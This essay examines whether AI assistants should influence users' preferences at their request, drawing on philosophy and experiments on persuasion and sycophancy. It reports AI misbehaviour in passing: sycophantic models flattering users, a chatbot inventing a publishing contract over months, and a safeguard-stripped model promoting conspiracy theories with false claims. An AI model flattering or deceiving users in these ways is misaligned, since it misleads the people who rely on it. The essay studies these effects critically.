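The assistant therefore shouldn't argue for staying. But it also shouldn't just refuse, because she may have serious reasons to hesitate, such as threats from him or having nowhere to take the children. It could ask whether she is safe and what has made her doubt the plan, and tell her how to reach a domestic violence service that can help her decide when and how to go. That might delay her departure without persuading her that she ought to stay. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulativeness as the vice of influencing people too much. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, for example by not trying to stop a drunk friend from driving home. A strict influence block would require the assistant to show something like that second vice here.

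A student who finds his own politics lukewarm asks an assistant to make him more extreme, without saying what position he wants to end up with. Each step would change what he considers moderate, so neither he nor the assistant could tell when it had done what he asked. He can't know what views he is being led toward, and he would become less able to stop the influence as he changed, because a convinced radical has less reason to want to. He could solve both problems by naming a position. If he asks for the best case for pacifism or for abolishing private property, he is making an ordinary request for persuasion. If the position he names involves violence, the company can refuse in order to protect the people threatened by it.

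A smoker who has failed to quit five times writes, "Manipulate me. Use whatever works." *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) defines manipulation as happening without the target's permission, which would make her request impossible to fulfil. Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist who writes about nudging, thinks that people who agree to a manipulative nudge may still be manipulated but that their autonomy "remains unviolated". He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled automatically. The two views differ mainly over what to call manipulation, and both suggest that the usual objection doesn't apply to whatever she has permitted. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* also supports her case, arguing that manipulating people against smoking is easier to defend than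 most manipulation because it counters the manipulation that tobacco companies have already used on them.

Taken literally, though, "whatever works" would include forging a letter from her doctor or turning her daughter against her, which she almost certainly doesn't mean. Her assistant's developer may not know what tactics it would use, either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that models trained on human writing can pick up manipulative strategies and reproduce them without instruction. The assistant could instead list some tactics, such as guilt, pictures of diseased lungs or a count of smoke-free days, and ask which ones she accepts. The list should not include lies about her health, because she would rely on them in other decisions too.

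### When the assistant produced the request

These judgements assume that the request began with the user. But an assistant that can shape what people want can also lead them to ask for its influence, and exempting requested influence would then protect manipulation. This objection is more serious than doubts about capacity or scope, because the better an assistant is at changing minds, the less anyone can infer from a user's request.

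An assistant's part in causing a request can't be enough to disqualify it. A patient who asks for an operation after her doctor mentions it has still asked for it. Pettigrew notes that outside influences help form nearly all our preferences, and he distinguishes between them by how they do so. His argument concerns unjust social pressure, but it extends naturally to assistants. If a woman asks for exercise coaching after her assistant showed her the evidence on heart disease, or after she enjoyed a fortnight of walks it suggested, she had what she needed to decide for herself. If instead it told her every day how miserable inactive people are and never mentioned anyone who is happy without sport, she lacked other ways of thinking about the question, and her request deserves much less weight. It may still deserve some, since Pettigrew considers such consent only partly ineffective.

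These histories are hard to tell apart in practice. Asking the user isn't enough because, as Xu and colleagues observe, people who have gradually handed over their judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied. Reading the conversations helps only sometimes. The instructions for classifying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* count a choice as autonomous if the user weighed the AI's input against her own judgement and chose deliberately, even if things went badly. But if a user follows the AI's suggestions and it is unclear whether her autonomy was compromised, the instructions call for the answer "unknown".

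Companies could try to avoid the problem by accepting only requests that users make before their first conversation. The assistant can't have induced those requests, although the company's advertising might have. But new users know the least about what they are asking for, and many good requests come up later. If a man discovers through months of conversation that he can't bear criticism, it would be perverse to ignore what he then asks for because he learned this from the assistant.

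The company could also ask for confirmation outside the conversation, on a page that people have written and the assistant can't alter. The page would describe the likely effects and mention other ways to get help, perhaps including a doctor or a friend to talk to first. This protects a user from pressure in the moment and may show her alternatives that the assistant left out. It does less about months of influence, because her mind has already changed by the time she reads the page. People will also click through the page without reading it if it appears too often.

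A waiting period works well against sudden enthusiasm, but it has a similar weakness. If the user keeps talking to the assistant while she waits, it has another week to influence her. The assistant would have to avoid the subject during that time, or she would have to stop using the assistant. Users can also lose their resolve during the delay, so a smoker who is ready to quit tonight may not be ready next week.

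The user's record over time is better evidence, especially if it begins before she started using the assistant. If she joined a running club and dropped out three years before she opened the app, her wish to run did not come from the assistant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers giving AI systems information about users' values and goals, or asking users to judge afterwards how well a system respected their preferences. It also warns that a poor model of what someone wants on reflection could undermine her autonomy. Relying on a record can also mislead because it favours requests that fit a person's past, so a user who has truly changed her mind looks as suspicious as one whose mind the assistant has changed.

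Each of these checks concerns an individual user, but a company could also look for induced requests across all its users. It could stop the assistant from raising fitness with a randomly chosen group, then compare how often that group and everyone else ask for coaching. If everyone else asked far more often, the assistant would be inducing many of their requests. The company couldn't tell from this which requests were induced or whether the assistant had used evidence or pressure, but it would learn how far to trust requests in general and which conversations to examine.

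Incentives also help to sort requests by how likely the assistant is to have induced them. Training that rewards engagement could lead an assistant to induce requests for more coaching sessions, but gives it no reason to induce the request "help me use you less". Blocking the latter for fear of inducement would be absurd. The fear is also weak when a new user asks an assistant to change his mind about taxes and wants one evening's argument. It is strongest when someone who has talked to an assistant daily for a year asks it for a lasting change that will keep her talking to it, by methods other than argument. An exception for requests could therefore require more evidence for the long-term user's request and none for the new user's.

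### A considered wish or a symptom

People who object to blocks can argue more broadly that someone who asks for coaching, persuasion or a challenge has often thought about her own mind more carefully than most people do, and has concluded that something in it should change. On this view, a company that treats her request as a sign of vulnerability mistakes evidence of good judgement for evidence of poor judgement. She can't correct the mistake by insisting, because that makes her look more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues hold that respect requires treating a user's description of her own situation as evidence and not as a symptom. They also think that a block can do harm, because users who can't get emotional support from one assistant may turn to role-play communities or to downloadable models with fewer safeguards.

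The reply is that a typed sentence is weak evidence of a considered wish. People write to assistants when they are bored, drunk or curious about what it will say. Someone who tells an assistant that she wishes she didn't care about money may have thought about it for years or only just had the idea. Even if she means it, the wish may be weak. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cautions that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, as it would if an assistant tried to rid a contented gourmet of his love of food because he once said he ought to care less about it. Xu and colleagues themselves deny that "surface consent" is evidence of autonomy, and hold that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation.

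Both sides have a point, but weak evidence of what the woman wants is a reason to look for more evidence rather than to block the assistant. A doctor who has heard one sentence from a patient asks questions before deciding whether to operate. An assistant can likewise ask the woman what she would like to be different in three months, what she has already tried, and whether anyone else wants this change more than she does. Her answers may be unreliable too, but they are more informative than her first message, and answering gives her a chance to notice that she didn't really mean it.

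The questions an assistant asks before helping should be in proportion to the request. Someone who wants to lose a religious faith or an old resentment has reason to welcome them, but a user who just wants the best objections to her essay might find having to explain why more insulting than a refusal.

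## When the user before the change and the user after it disagree

An assistant can ask a user what she wants today, but she may want something else next month. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would overrule what she wants now, but helping would ignore an instruction she gave for just this situation.

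Their would-be poet, Derek, is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. But if he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life. Unlike Alice, who wanted protection from a later wish, Derek wants a change that he will later wish he could undo.

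Defenders of nudging would ask which outcome leaves Alice and Derek better off "as judged by themselves". Each of them gives one answer before the change and another after it, so somebody has to decide when to ask. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a case where this test helps even less. Mary's default health plan is cheap and covers little, and she prefers it. If her default were instead an expensive plan that covers a lot, she would prefer that one. Since she would be content either way, nobody can use her contentment to decide which default to choose.

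Sunstein concedes that his criterion gives no unique answer in such cases, although it still rules out outcomes that people would dislike. He thinks planners then have to consider more directly what makes people's lives go well. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise call the criterion "indeterminate" for choices that transform a person's life. It rules out even less when an assistant is persuasive, because the assistant could bring users to like a great many outcomes.

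### Preference architecture

Critics of libertarian paternalism discuss this problem under the name "preference architecture". Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges as helping people reach their own ends, but the way choices are presented also shapes those ends. A cafeteria that puts salad first for ten years will probably change what its customers like, and workers may take a default pension plan as advice or get used to it.

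This leaves defenders of nudging with a dilemma. If steering people's choices for their own good is justified because some influence on choices is unavoidable, the same reasoning justifies steering their preferences, and defenders can no longer claim to leave people's ends alone. If that reasoning fails for preferences, it fails for choices too. Sunstein imagines Gretchen, who knowingly enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer rearranges the cafeteria, after which she chooses and enjoys salad. She approves of the result, but Sunstein admits that such approval may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

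A block that protects existing preferences runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose custom has given most people in a country a taste for unhealthy food, and the government nudges people back towards that food when they start to eat differently. Each person might welcome the nudge, but the government would be helping to preserve the custom. A company that only stops its assistant from changing tastes does something milder. But users' tastes come partly from advertising, other apps and perhaps last year's version of the same assistant, so the company can't assume that users' current preferences are more truly their own than the ones they might acquire.

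An assistant may have other reasons to leave users' preferences alone. Users may not have agreed to let it change them, and it may be dangerous for a powerful company to shape people's goals. The first reason doesn't apply when a user asks for the change. The second still does, but it is a reason to distrust the company, and it would apply even if advertisers had created all of users' present preferences.

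One proposal is that governments should influence only loosely held preferences, and only towards things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as health and savings. Citizens would settle conflicts between these goods by democratic debate. An assistant that followed this rule could encourage Gretchen to eat salad if she had no firm tastes, but it could not try to influence Derek's view of poetry. The rule also suits companies less well than governments, because users don't vote on how a company trains its assistant.

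### Deferring to the earlier user

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Homer's hero the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release, and they respect him by doing so. Alice's request to her assistant has the same structure, and many people could use a similar arrangement. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70 percent said they did.

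It is less clear why a wish should still count once the person has dropped it. According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit held that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The abstract of *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. Someone who wants an ice cream this afternoon doesn't want it tonight if she has lost her appetite. Alice, by contrast, wanted the assistant to refuse her even if she changed her mind. The speaker argues that fulfilling a past desire of this second kind doesn't add to a person's well-being either. If that is right, the assistant should hold Alice to her instruction because of what fast food will do to her, or because she still partly wants to eat well, and not because it owes something to her past self.

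In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) presents a harder case than Alice's. A young Russian nobleman intends to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He fears losing his ideals, so he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift. Years later he asks her to let him revoke it. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. But if the older man has changed so much that he is almost someone else, it is hard to see why the younger man should decide what happens to the older man's property. Alice is still the same person when she wants a burger, and the argument for refusing her depends on that.

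Always deferring to the earlier user would also trap people in their earlier views. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to maximise his initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he was about to question them. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when training began, the system would be trained to keep him believing in them and to draw him back if he lost interest.

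But the earlier user's preferences sometimes favour a change. A system that judged everything by Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Deference to the earlier user therefore supports refusing Alice her burger but helping Derek with his poems, so it doesn't support an assistant that refuses to help anyone change.

### Deferring to the later user

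Someone who has lived with a change usually knows more about it than someone who is only considering it. Sunstein's example is Jonathan, who liked to talk on the phone while driving until vivid warnings stopped him. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Kanwal and Tran include this kind of hindsight in their proposal, which limits how strongly a person, judging by her final preferences, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

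Users' approval in hindsight is a poor safeguard when an assistant can change what they approve of. Carroll and colleagues warn that maximising users' final preferences would give a system "carte blanche" to influence them. They think the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people compare finished replies, comes close to this and may reward flattery. Kanwal and Tran rely partly on hindsight but also limit the influence itself.

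Later approval of a choice can mislead even when nobody has been manipulated. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that child rather than another. But her later gladness is clearly no reason to conceive now.

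By this standard, an assistant is wrong to refuse to help with a change whenever the user would have been glad of it afterwards. But a sufficiently persuasive assistant could make users glad of nearly any change, so even refusals that protect people from manipulation would count as mistakes.

### Giving weight to both

Pettigrew argues that nudging a person into a change can be wrong even if they favour it both before and after. Requiring approval at both times is therefore a natural compromise but not a sufficient one. In his example, a man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts a child, those ratings will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting would replace a life he now values at 120 with one he will value at 12. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him into adopting.

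His solution is to treat a person as a collection of selves at different times and let the present one choose on behalf of them all, giving a weight to each. If the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and one quarter to his future self, the options score as follows:

Adopting: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

Not adopting: ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

The weighted scores favour remaining childless. In a second case, a man currently rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would rate them at 128 and 4 if he adopted. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and not adopting scores 12. Pettigrew concludes that nudging him towards adoption could be legitimate, even though he now prefers to have no children, provided the weights he would use afterwards also favour adoption.

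Each person decides how much weight to give their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew thinks people normally owe each self some weight, but owe none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent and may give less to one they hardly recognise. If someone hasn't set any weights, a government needs strong evidence of how they would set them before it nudges them. A company would rarely have such evidence about a user, though its assistant could at least ask how much the user cares about what they will think in ten years.

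The second example also shows how an assistant could exploit the method. The future self's rating of 128 is so high that adopting wins whenever he has more than one thirtieth of the weight. An assistant that could make people adore the outcome could use this method to justify almost any change. A user could give no weight to a future self whose delight the assistant had engineered, but then she would be judging how the change came about as well as who approves of it.

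Pettigrew's view gives little support to a general refusal to let AI assistants change users' minds. A company that rules out all such changes gives no weight to future selves who would have welcomed them, and it decides this for every user, including those who would have given their future selves a lot of weight.

### Judging how the change came about

Alice might ask for fast food because it is eleven at night and she has had a miserable day. She might ask because her doctor told her that her health problems are over. Or she might ask because the assistant has spent months soothing her worries. She could type the same words each time, and a rule that always favours the earlier or the later Alice would treat the three requests alike. Many people would want to treat them differently because their causes differ.

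Several writers on AI take this approach. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) asks whether users are working towards a future they have considered and chosen, or one the system has made convincing. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* contrasts philosophical inquiry, its model for changing one's views autonomously, with rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt for a new life if they confront the decision as their own, convert if something overpowers their agency, and drift if they end up in the new life by inertia. Ji adds that people can be happy in a life they drifted into and miserable in one they opted for. On this view, an assistant may help Derek become a poet if he understands what he is choosing, even though he will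 dislike being one.

But people also judge the process at a particular time, and the change may affect that judgement. Pettigrew points out that a man whom the government has nudged into parenthood may sincerely endorse his new ends and the way he came by them, which satisfies the endorsement account of autonomy. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge can be wrong, because an actor with so much power over people's lives shouldn't shape their ends. A company could try to avoid this difficulty with standards that don't depend on the user's approval, such as requiring the assistant to tell the truth and accept a refusal. Those standards seem sound, but the soothing that changed Alice's mind might meet both.

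Of these views, this one gives the least support to an assistant that refuses to help with any change of this sort. It gives reasons to rule out certain methods, such as wearing Alice down, but not a change she could reach by better ones.

### Sour grapes

A preference that no assistant has influenced may also have a bad history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls such preferences adaptive, because people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. Suppose a woman left school at fifteen to look after her brothers and says she never wanted to study. An assistant that accepts this and never mentions evening classes doesn't change her preference. But she may have formed it only because she couldn't study then, and now she can.

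Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, which he considers compatible with autonomy. A runner who has ruined his knee might set out to enjoy swimming. He can do this without persuading himself that running was never fun, whereas the fox has to think badly of the grapes. If an assistant helps the runner at his request, his new love of swimming is arguably more his own than the woman's old indifference to study.

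The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to change a contented person's mind can call her contentment sour grapes. The woman may have thought about studying and decided she would rather have a garden, and an assistant can't tell from a sentence or two whether she did. It can mention that the local college runs a free course for adults, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. Even that would be influence if it changed her mind, and a strict block would forbid it to protect a preference that one fact might have overturned.

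### Values the user can't yet appreciate

A student signs up for a music class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet appreciate. The first symphony bores her. If she followed her present tastes, she would drop the class, and she doesn't yet have the tastes that would justify staying. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls her effort to acquire them aspiration. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that the process is gradual, with fits and starts, and that even people who decide to become parents rarely leap into it. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning roughly that she acts on a value she only partly grasps so far.

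A student who aspires to better taste in music already distrusts her present taste, so her case isn't simply a disagreement between the earlier and the later user. Callard writes, in a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, that aspirants need parents, teachers and coaches because they see that "their own conceptions of value are insufficient". An assistant that won't try to interest the student in Brahms because she doesn't like him withholds the help she came for.

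Assistants can also be bad teachers. Ji worries that they turn a half-formed wish into a confident plan before the person has had time to test it, and gives a real example. A security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time found a chatbot that praised his work at length. Over several months, it went on to offer him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. The chatbot had made all of this up. The guard eventually printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

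A ban on deception would have covered the invented contract. A broader block might have stopped the flattery, but it would also have stopped the chatbot from telling him which poems were weak, since that would have changed his opinion of them. An aspiring poet needs that criticism, and the guard had few other people to ask for it.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a further doubt about anyone's ability to advise on such changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and alter their core preferences. Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a humane vampire, who drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell you it is wonderful. But they are judging as vampires, and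 you can't know beforehand what it is like to be one.

An assistant that reports how many parents are glad they had children is in the same position as those friends. The figure is worth knowing, but it describes people whom parenthood has already changed. Paul thinks such choices are valuable partly because of what people discover by making them. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's remark that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation". Someone can therefore reasonably choose a new life because she wants to find out what it is like and who she will become. Paul's argument gives an assistant reason to admit what it can't predict, which Ji also recommends, and to be wary of recommending parenthood. But it doesn't justify refusing to help a woman who has decided to emigrate and wants to learn to feel at home.

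### Which user a block protects

An influence block favours the user as she is before the change, but not always what she wants. When an assistant refuses to motivate Derek, it protects his habit of not writing at the expense of his ambition to write. With an inaction baseline, a block may not preserve even the user's current preferences. If Alice's resolve would fade within a month without help, the fading counts as natural and the assistant's encouragement counts as influence. Her instruction to refuse fast food protects her only if the assistant obeys it, and a block on influence doesn't require the assistant to obey.

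Siding with the earlier user is often right. If she never asked to change, the company shouldn't give her new ambitions just because she would enjoy them later. If the assistant caused the later preference, her approval is poor evidence that the change was good for her. A change she couldn't reverse also calls for more caution than one she could try for a week. But waiting can be irreversible too. A forty-year-old woman who wants help getting over her fear of having children may lose the chance to have them if she waits.

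Blocking a change in a user's values isn't neutral, even when it is right. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant which anchors users to their present values may prevent the experiences through which people grow. This loss is hard to notice, because someone who would have come to love music never finds out what she missed. When an assistant changes a user for the worse, her friends may at least remember what she was like before. The paper's remedy, rapidly updating the assistant's model of the user's values, has the opposite bias, because it would quickly accept a taste for fast food that the assistant had encouraged.

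Alice's assistant can do better than either by finding out why she has changed her mind. If she has only had a bad day, it should remind her of what she asked for and decline to place the order. She can still order the food herself, so the refusal restricts her little. If her doctor has told her that she can eat what she likes, her old instruction has lost its purpose and the assistant should drop it. If months of the assistant's own reassurance led her to make the request, it should tell her so, correct anything it played down about her health, and keep to the original instruction until she has had a chance to think again.

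## What experiments show about persuasion, neutrality and agreement

Alice, Derek and Owen are invented, so their cases can't show how often an assistant's influence helps real people, or what happens to people an assistant doesn't challenge. Researchers have studied both questions, usually by paying people to talk to a chatbot and comparing their opinions before and after. These experiments are good at detecting influence but reveal much less about autonomy, because someone can rate a belief ten points lower without having wanted to change it, and may rate it higher again the next day.

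### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists used to assume that evidence alone could do little against conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments that cast doubt on this. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model condensed this into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory in conversation, and they rated the statement again. Belief fell by about 20 percent and the effect lasted two months, according to Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*

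Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. In two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults, they measured belief straight after the conversation. With the usual instructions, average belief fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Among those who had leaned towards their theory, about one in six ended up leaning against it in the first experiment and nearly one in four in the second.

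In one variation, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. This kind of persuasion therefore doesn't seem to need secrecy, so people could knowingly agree to it, unlike the unannounced influence that might work best on Owen's envy.

In another variation, the researchers instructed the model to inform people rather than persuade them, and belief fell by 11.6 points. A rule like OpenAI's 2024 default may therefore do little to reduce an assistant's influence if the assistant can still answer questions about the evidence. To prevent that influence, developers would have to stop it from giving relevant facts. But the informing model still offered counterarguments, which a stricter rule might forbid. Each variation also had only about 130 people, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at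 least six or seven points. They could have missed a smaller but noticeable drop in effect when the model informed rather than persuaded.

Only one variation clearly weakened the effect: when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by just 3.8 points. Most of the influence therefore seems to come from rational persuasion. Deference may play some part, since the conversations had more effect on people who trusted AI more. But they also worked on people with little trust in AI, and a single message without further discussion kept about 79 percent of the effect.

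*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the method to new events. The participants were Americans who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and 1,042 in the days after the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a model about the suspected conspiracy, while others read a fact sheet or discussed an unrelated topic with a model. Talking about the conspiracy reduced belief in it more than the alternatives did. One to two months later, there was an effect on other conspiracy beliefs in some analyses but not all.

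These results should encourage the man who wants to stop believing in a flat Earth. Even participants who called their theory very important to their worldview lowered their ratings by 8 points on average in the versions that used evidence. But he asked for help, whereas they had signed up for a paid study and named a belief they found convincing. Their lower ratings show that the model influenced them but don't show whether they were glad of it. The results also concern claims that evidence can refute. Coaching has to change someone's behavior over months, and a smoker who already accepts that cigarettes are harmful may still crave one, so these results are weak evidence that coaching would work.

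An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether chatbots help users by the users' own standards. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for each decision they were then randomly assigned to discuss it with a chatbot or not. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain compared with how much people's answers varied. On all kinds of question, it made people more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves.

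That confidence reflects the participant's own standards, but flattery could produce it too. The gain in accuracy makes this less worrying for questions with correct answers, but not for questions of taste or value. Together, the experiments give good support to the claim that assistants can change minds with evidence, and some support to the claim that people benefit. They provide little evidence about users who ask to change a value or a habit.

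### Assistants that agree, stay neutral or push back

An assistant that avoids challenging users may end up agreeing with them. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with people or flatters them when it shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

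Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Half of the assistants were sycophantic. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The differences were larger in an experiment with 804 people who read about someone else's conflict and answered from that person's perspective.

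The experiment with invented conflicts doesn't show that agreement by itself made people self-righteous. The other reply took the forum's side against the person, so the gap combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the research also doesn't show how either assistant compares with having none. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a seemingly neutral reply can also come across as agreement. Someone who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and gets only practical suggestions may assume that the assistant accepts X. This is plausible, but their comparison of sycophantic and critical replies doesn't test it.

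*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, including gun control and abortion. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The rise in extremity and certainty came from one-sided facts, not from praise, which mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in this research. An assistant that is merely polite may therefore entrench users less than one that gives them arguments for what they already think.

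Separating these effects requires a truly neutral version, and several experiments include one. The longest, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group used no assistant, and the others discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one.

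Someone who objects to blocks could read this as showing that neutrality leaves people as sure of themselves as flattery does. A defender could reply that neither neutrality nor flattery changes people's certainty, and only the challenging version lowers it. The defender's reading fits somewhat better, because certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism making people less sure rather than agreement making them surer.

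After three weeks, people who had used the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, which seems to partly explain their lower satisfaction. An assistant can therefore affect what people want from their friends without saying anything about those friends.

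Two smaller experiments counted how many people changed their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people spent about five minutes discussing whether economic growth helps the environment. The share who changed their stance was 59 percent with a chatbot that always disagreed, 33 percent with one that always agreed, and 31 percent with a balanced one that gave an argument on each side. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

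Nearly a third of people changed their minds after talking to the balanced chatbot, but people did so just as often after talking to one that agreed with everything. Many would probably have given a different answer when asked again anyway, though nobody can tell how many without a group that talked to no chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern with 200 people who discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week. Opinions changed in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between two sycophantic assistants, an ordinary one, and one told to judge claims on their merits. The last assistant seemed to make people lose confidence more often than the ordinary one did (in 13.9 percent of discussions compared with 3.6 percent), although the evidence was weaker after correcting for the number of tests.

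Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions without any chatbot. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the direction in which a participant was leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who were given a description of the experiment, 82 percent predicted that talking to AI would drive these people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but didn't drive people apart either.

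The most likely explanation is that people learned from the arguments and facts they heard, and discounted the flattery because they expected it. The decisions were also fairly unfamiliar, so people could learn a lot from a few sentences. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has less to learn, which may be why Rathje and colleagues found that agreement made people more extreme.

The agreeable assistant changed its users' decisions, though not in the expected direction. This counts against both the claim that such an assistant always entrenches its users and the claim that it leaves them as they were. Help with writing can also affect users' views. Song and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with an AI whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue became more likely to adopt that side themselves.

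None of these experiments tested a polite refusal to discuss the question, the reply that matters most to the objection. Ibrahim and colleagues' study is the best comparison of neutral, agreeing and challenging versions of one assistant, but its neutral version still gave people several perspectives to think about, while an assistant that says it is "not here to persuade" gives them none. The evidence supports the premise that an assistant's manner affects users even when it isn't trying to persuade them, but it doesn't show whether a refusal entrenches the man who believes in a flat Earth. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this by giving some people the refusal and others no reply, then asking both groups about their belief again a month later.

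### How openly given advice can mislead

If developers let assistants persuade people, users need a way to tell good persuasion from bad. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first, the researchers removed nearly all safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to argue either for or against the theory. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, while arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards was about equally persuasive in both directions.

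Participants didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse information. They rated the model that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and thought its arguments were stronger, even though about a quarter of its checkable claims were false. On average, arguing against a theory was no more persuasive than arguing for one, although it produced more of the very large changes. People who ask an assistant to persuade them can't rely on their impression of the conversation to protect them from false information.

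Telling the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11 points. The model still misled people somewhat, perhaps because a speaker can support a false conclusion by choosing among true statements. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, but ordinary users get no such correction unless someone notices that the assistant has misled them.

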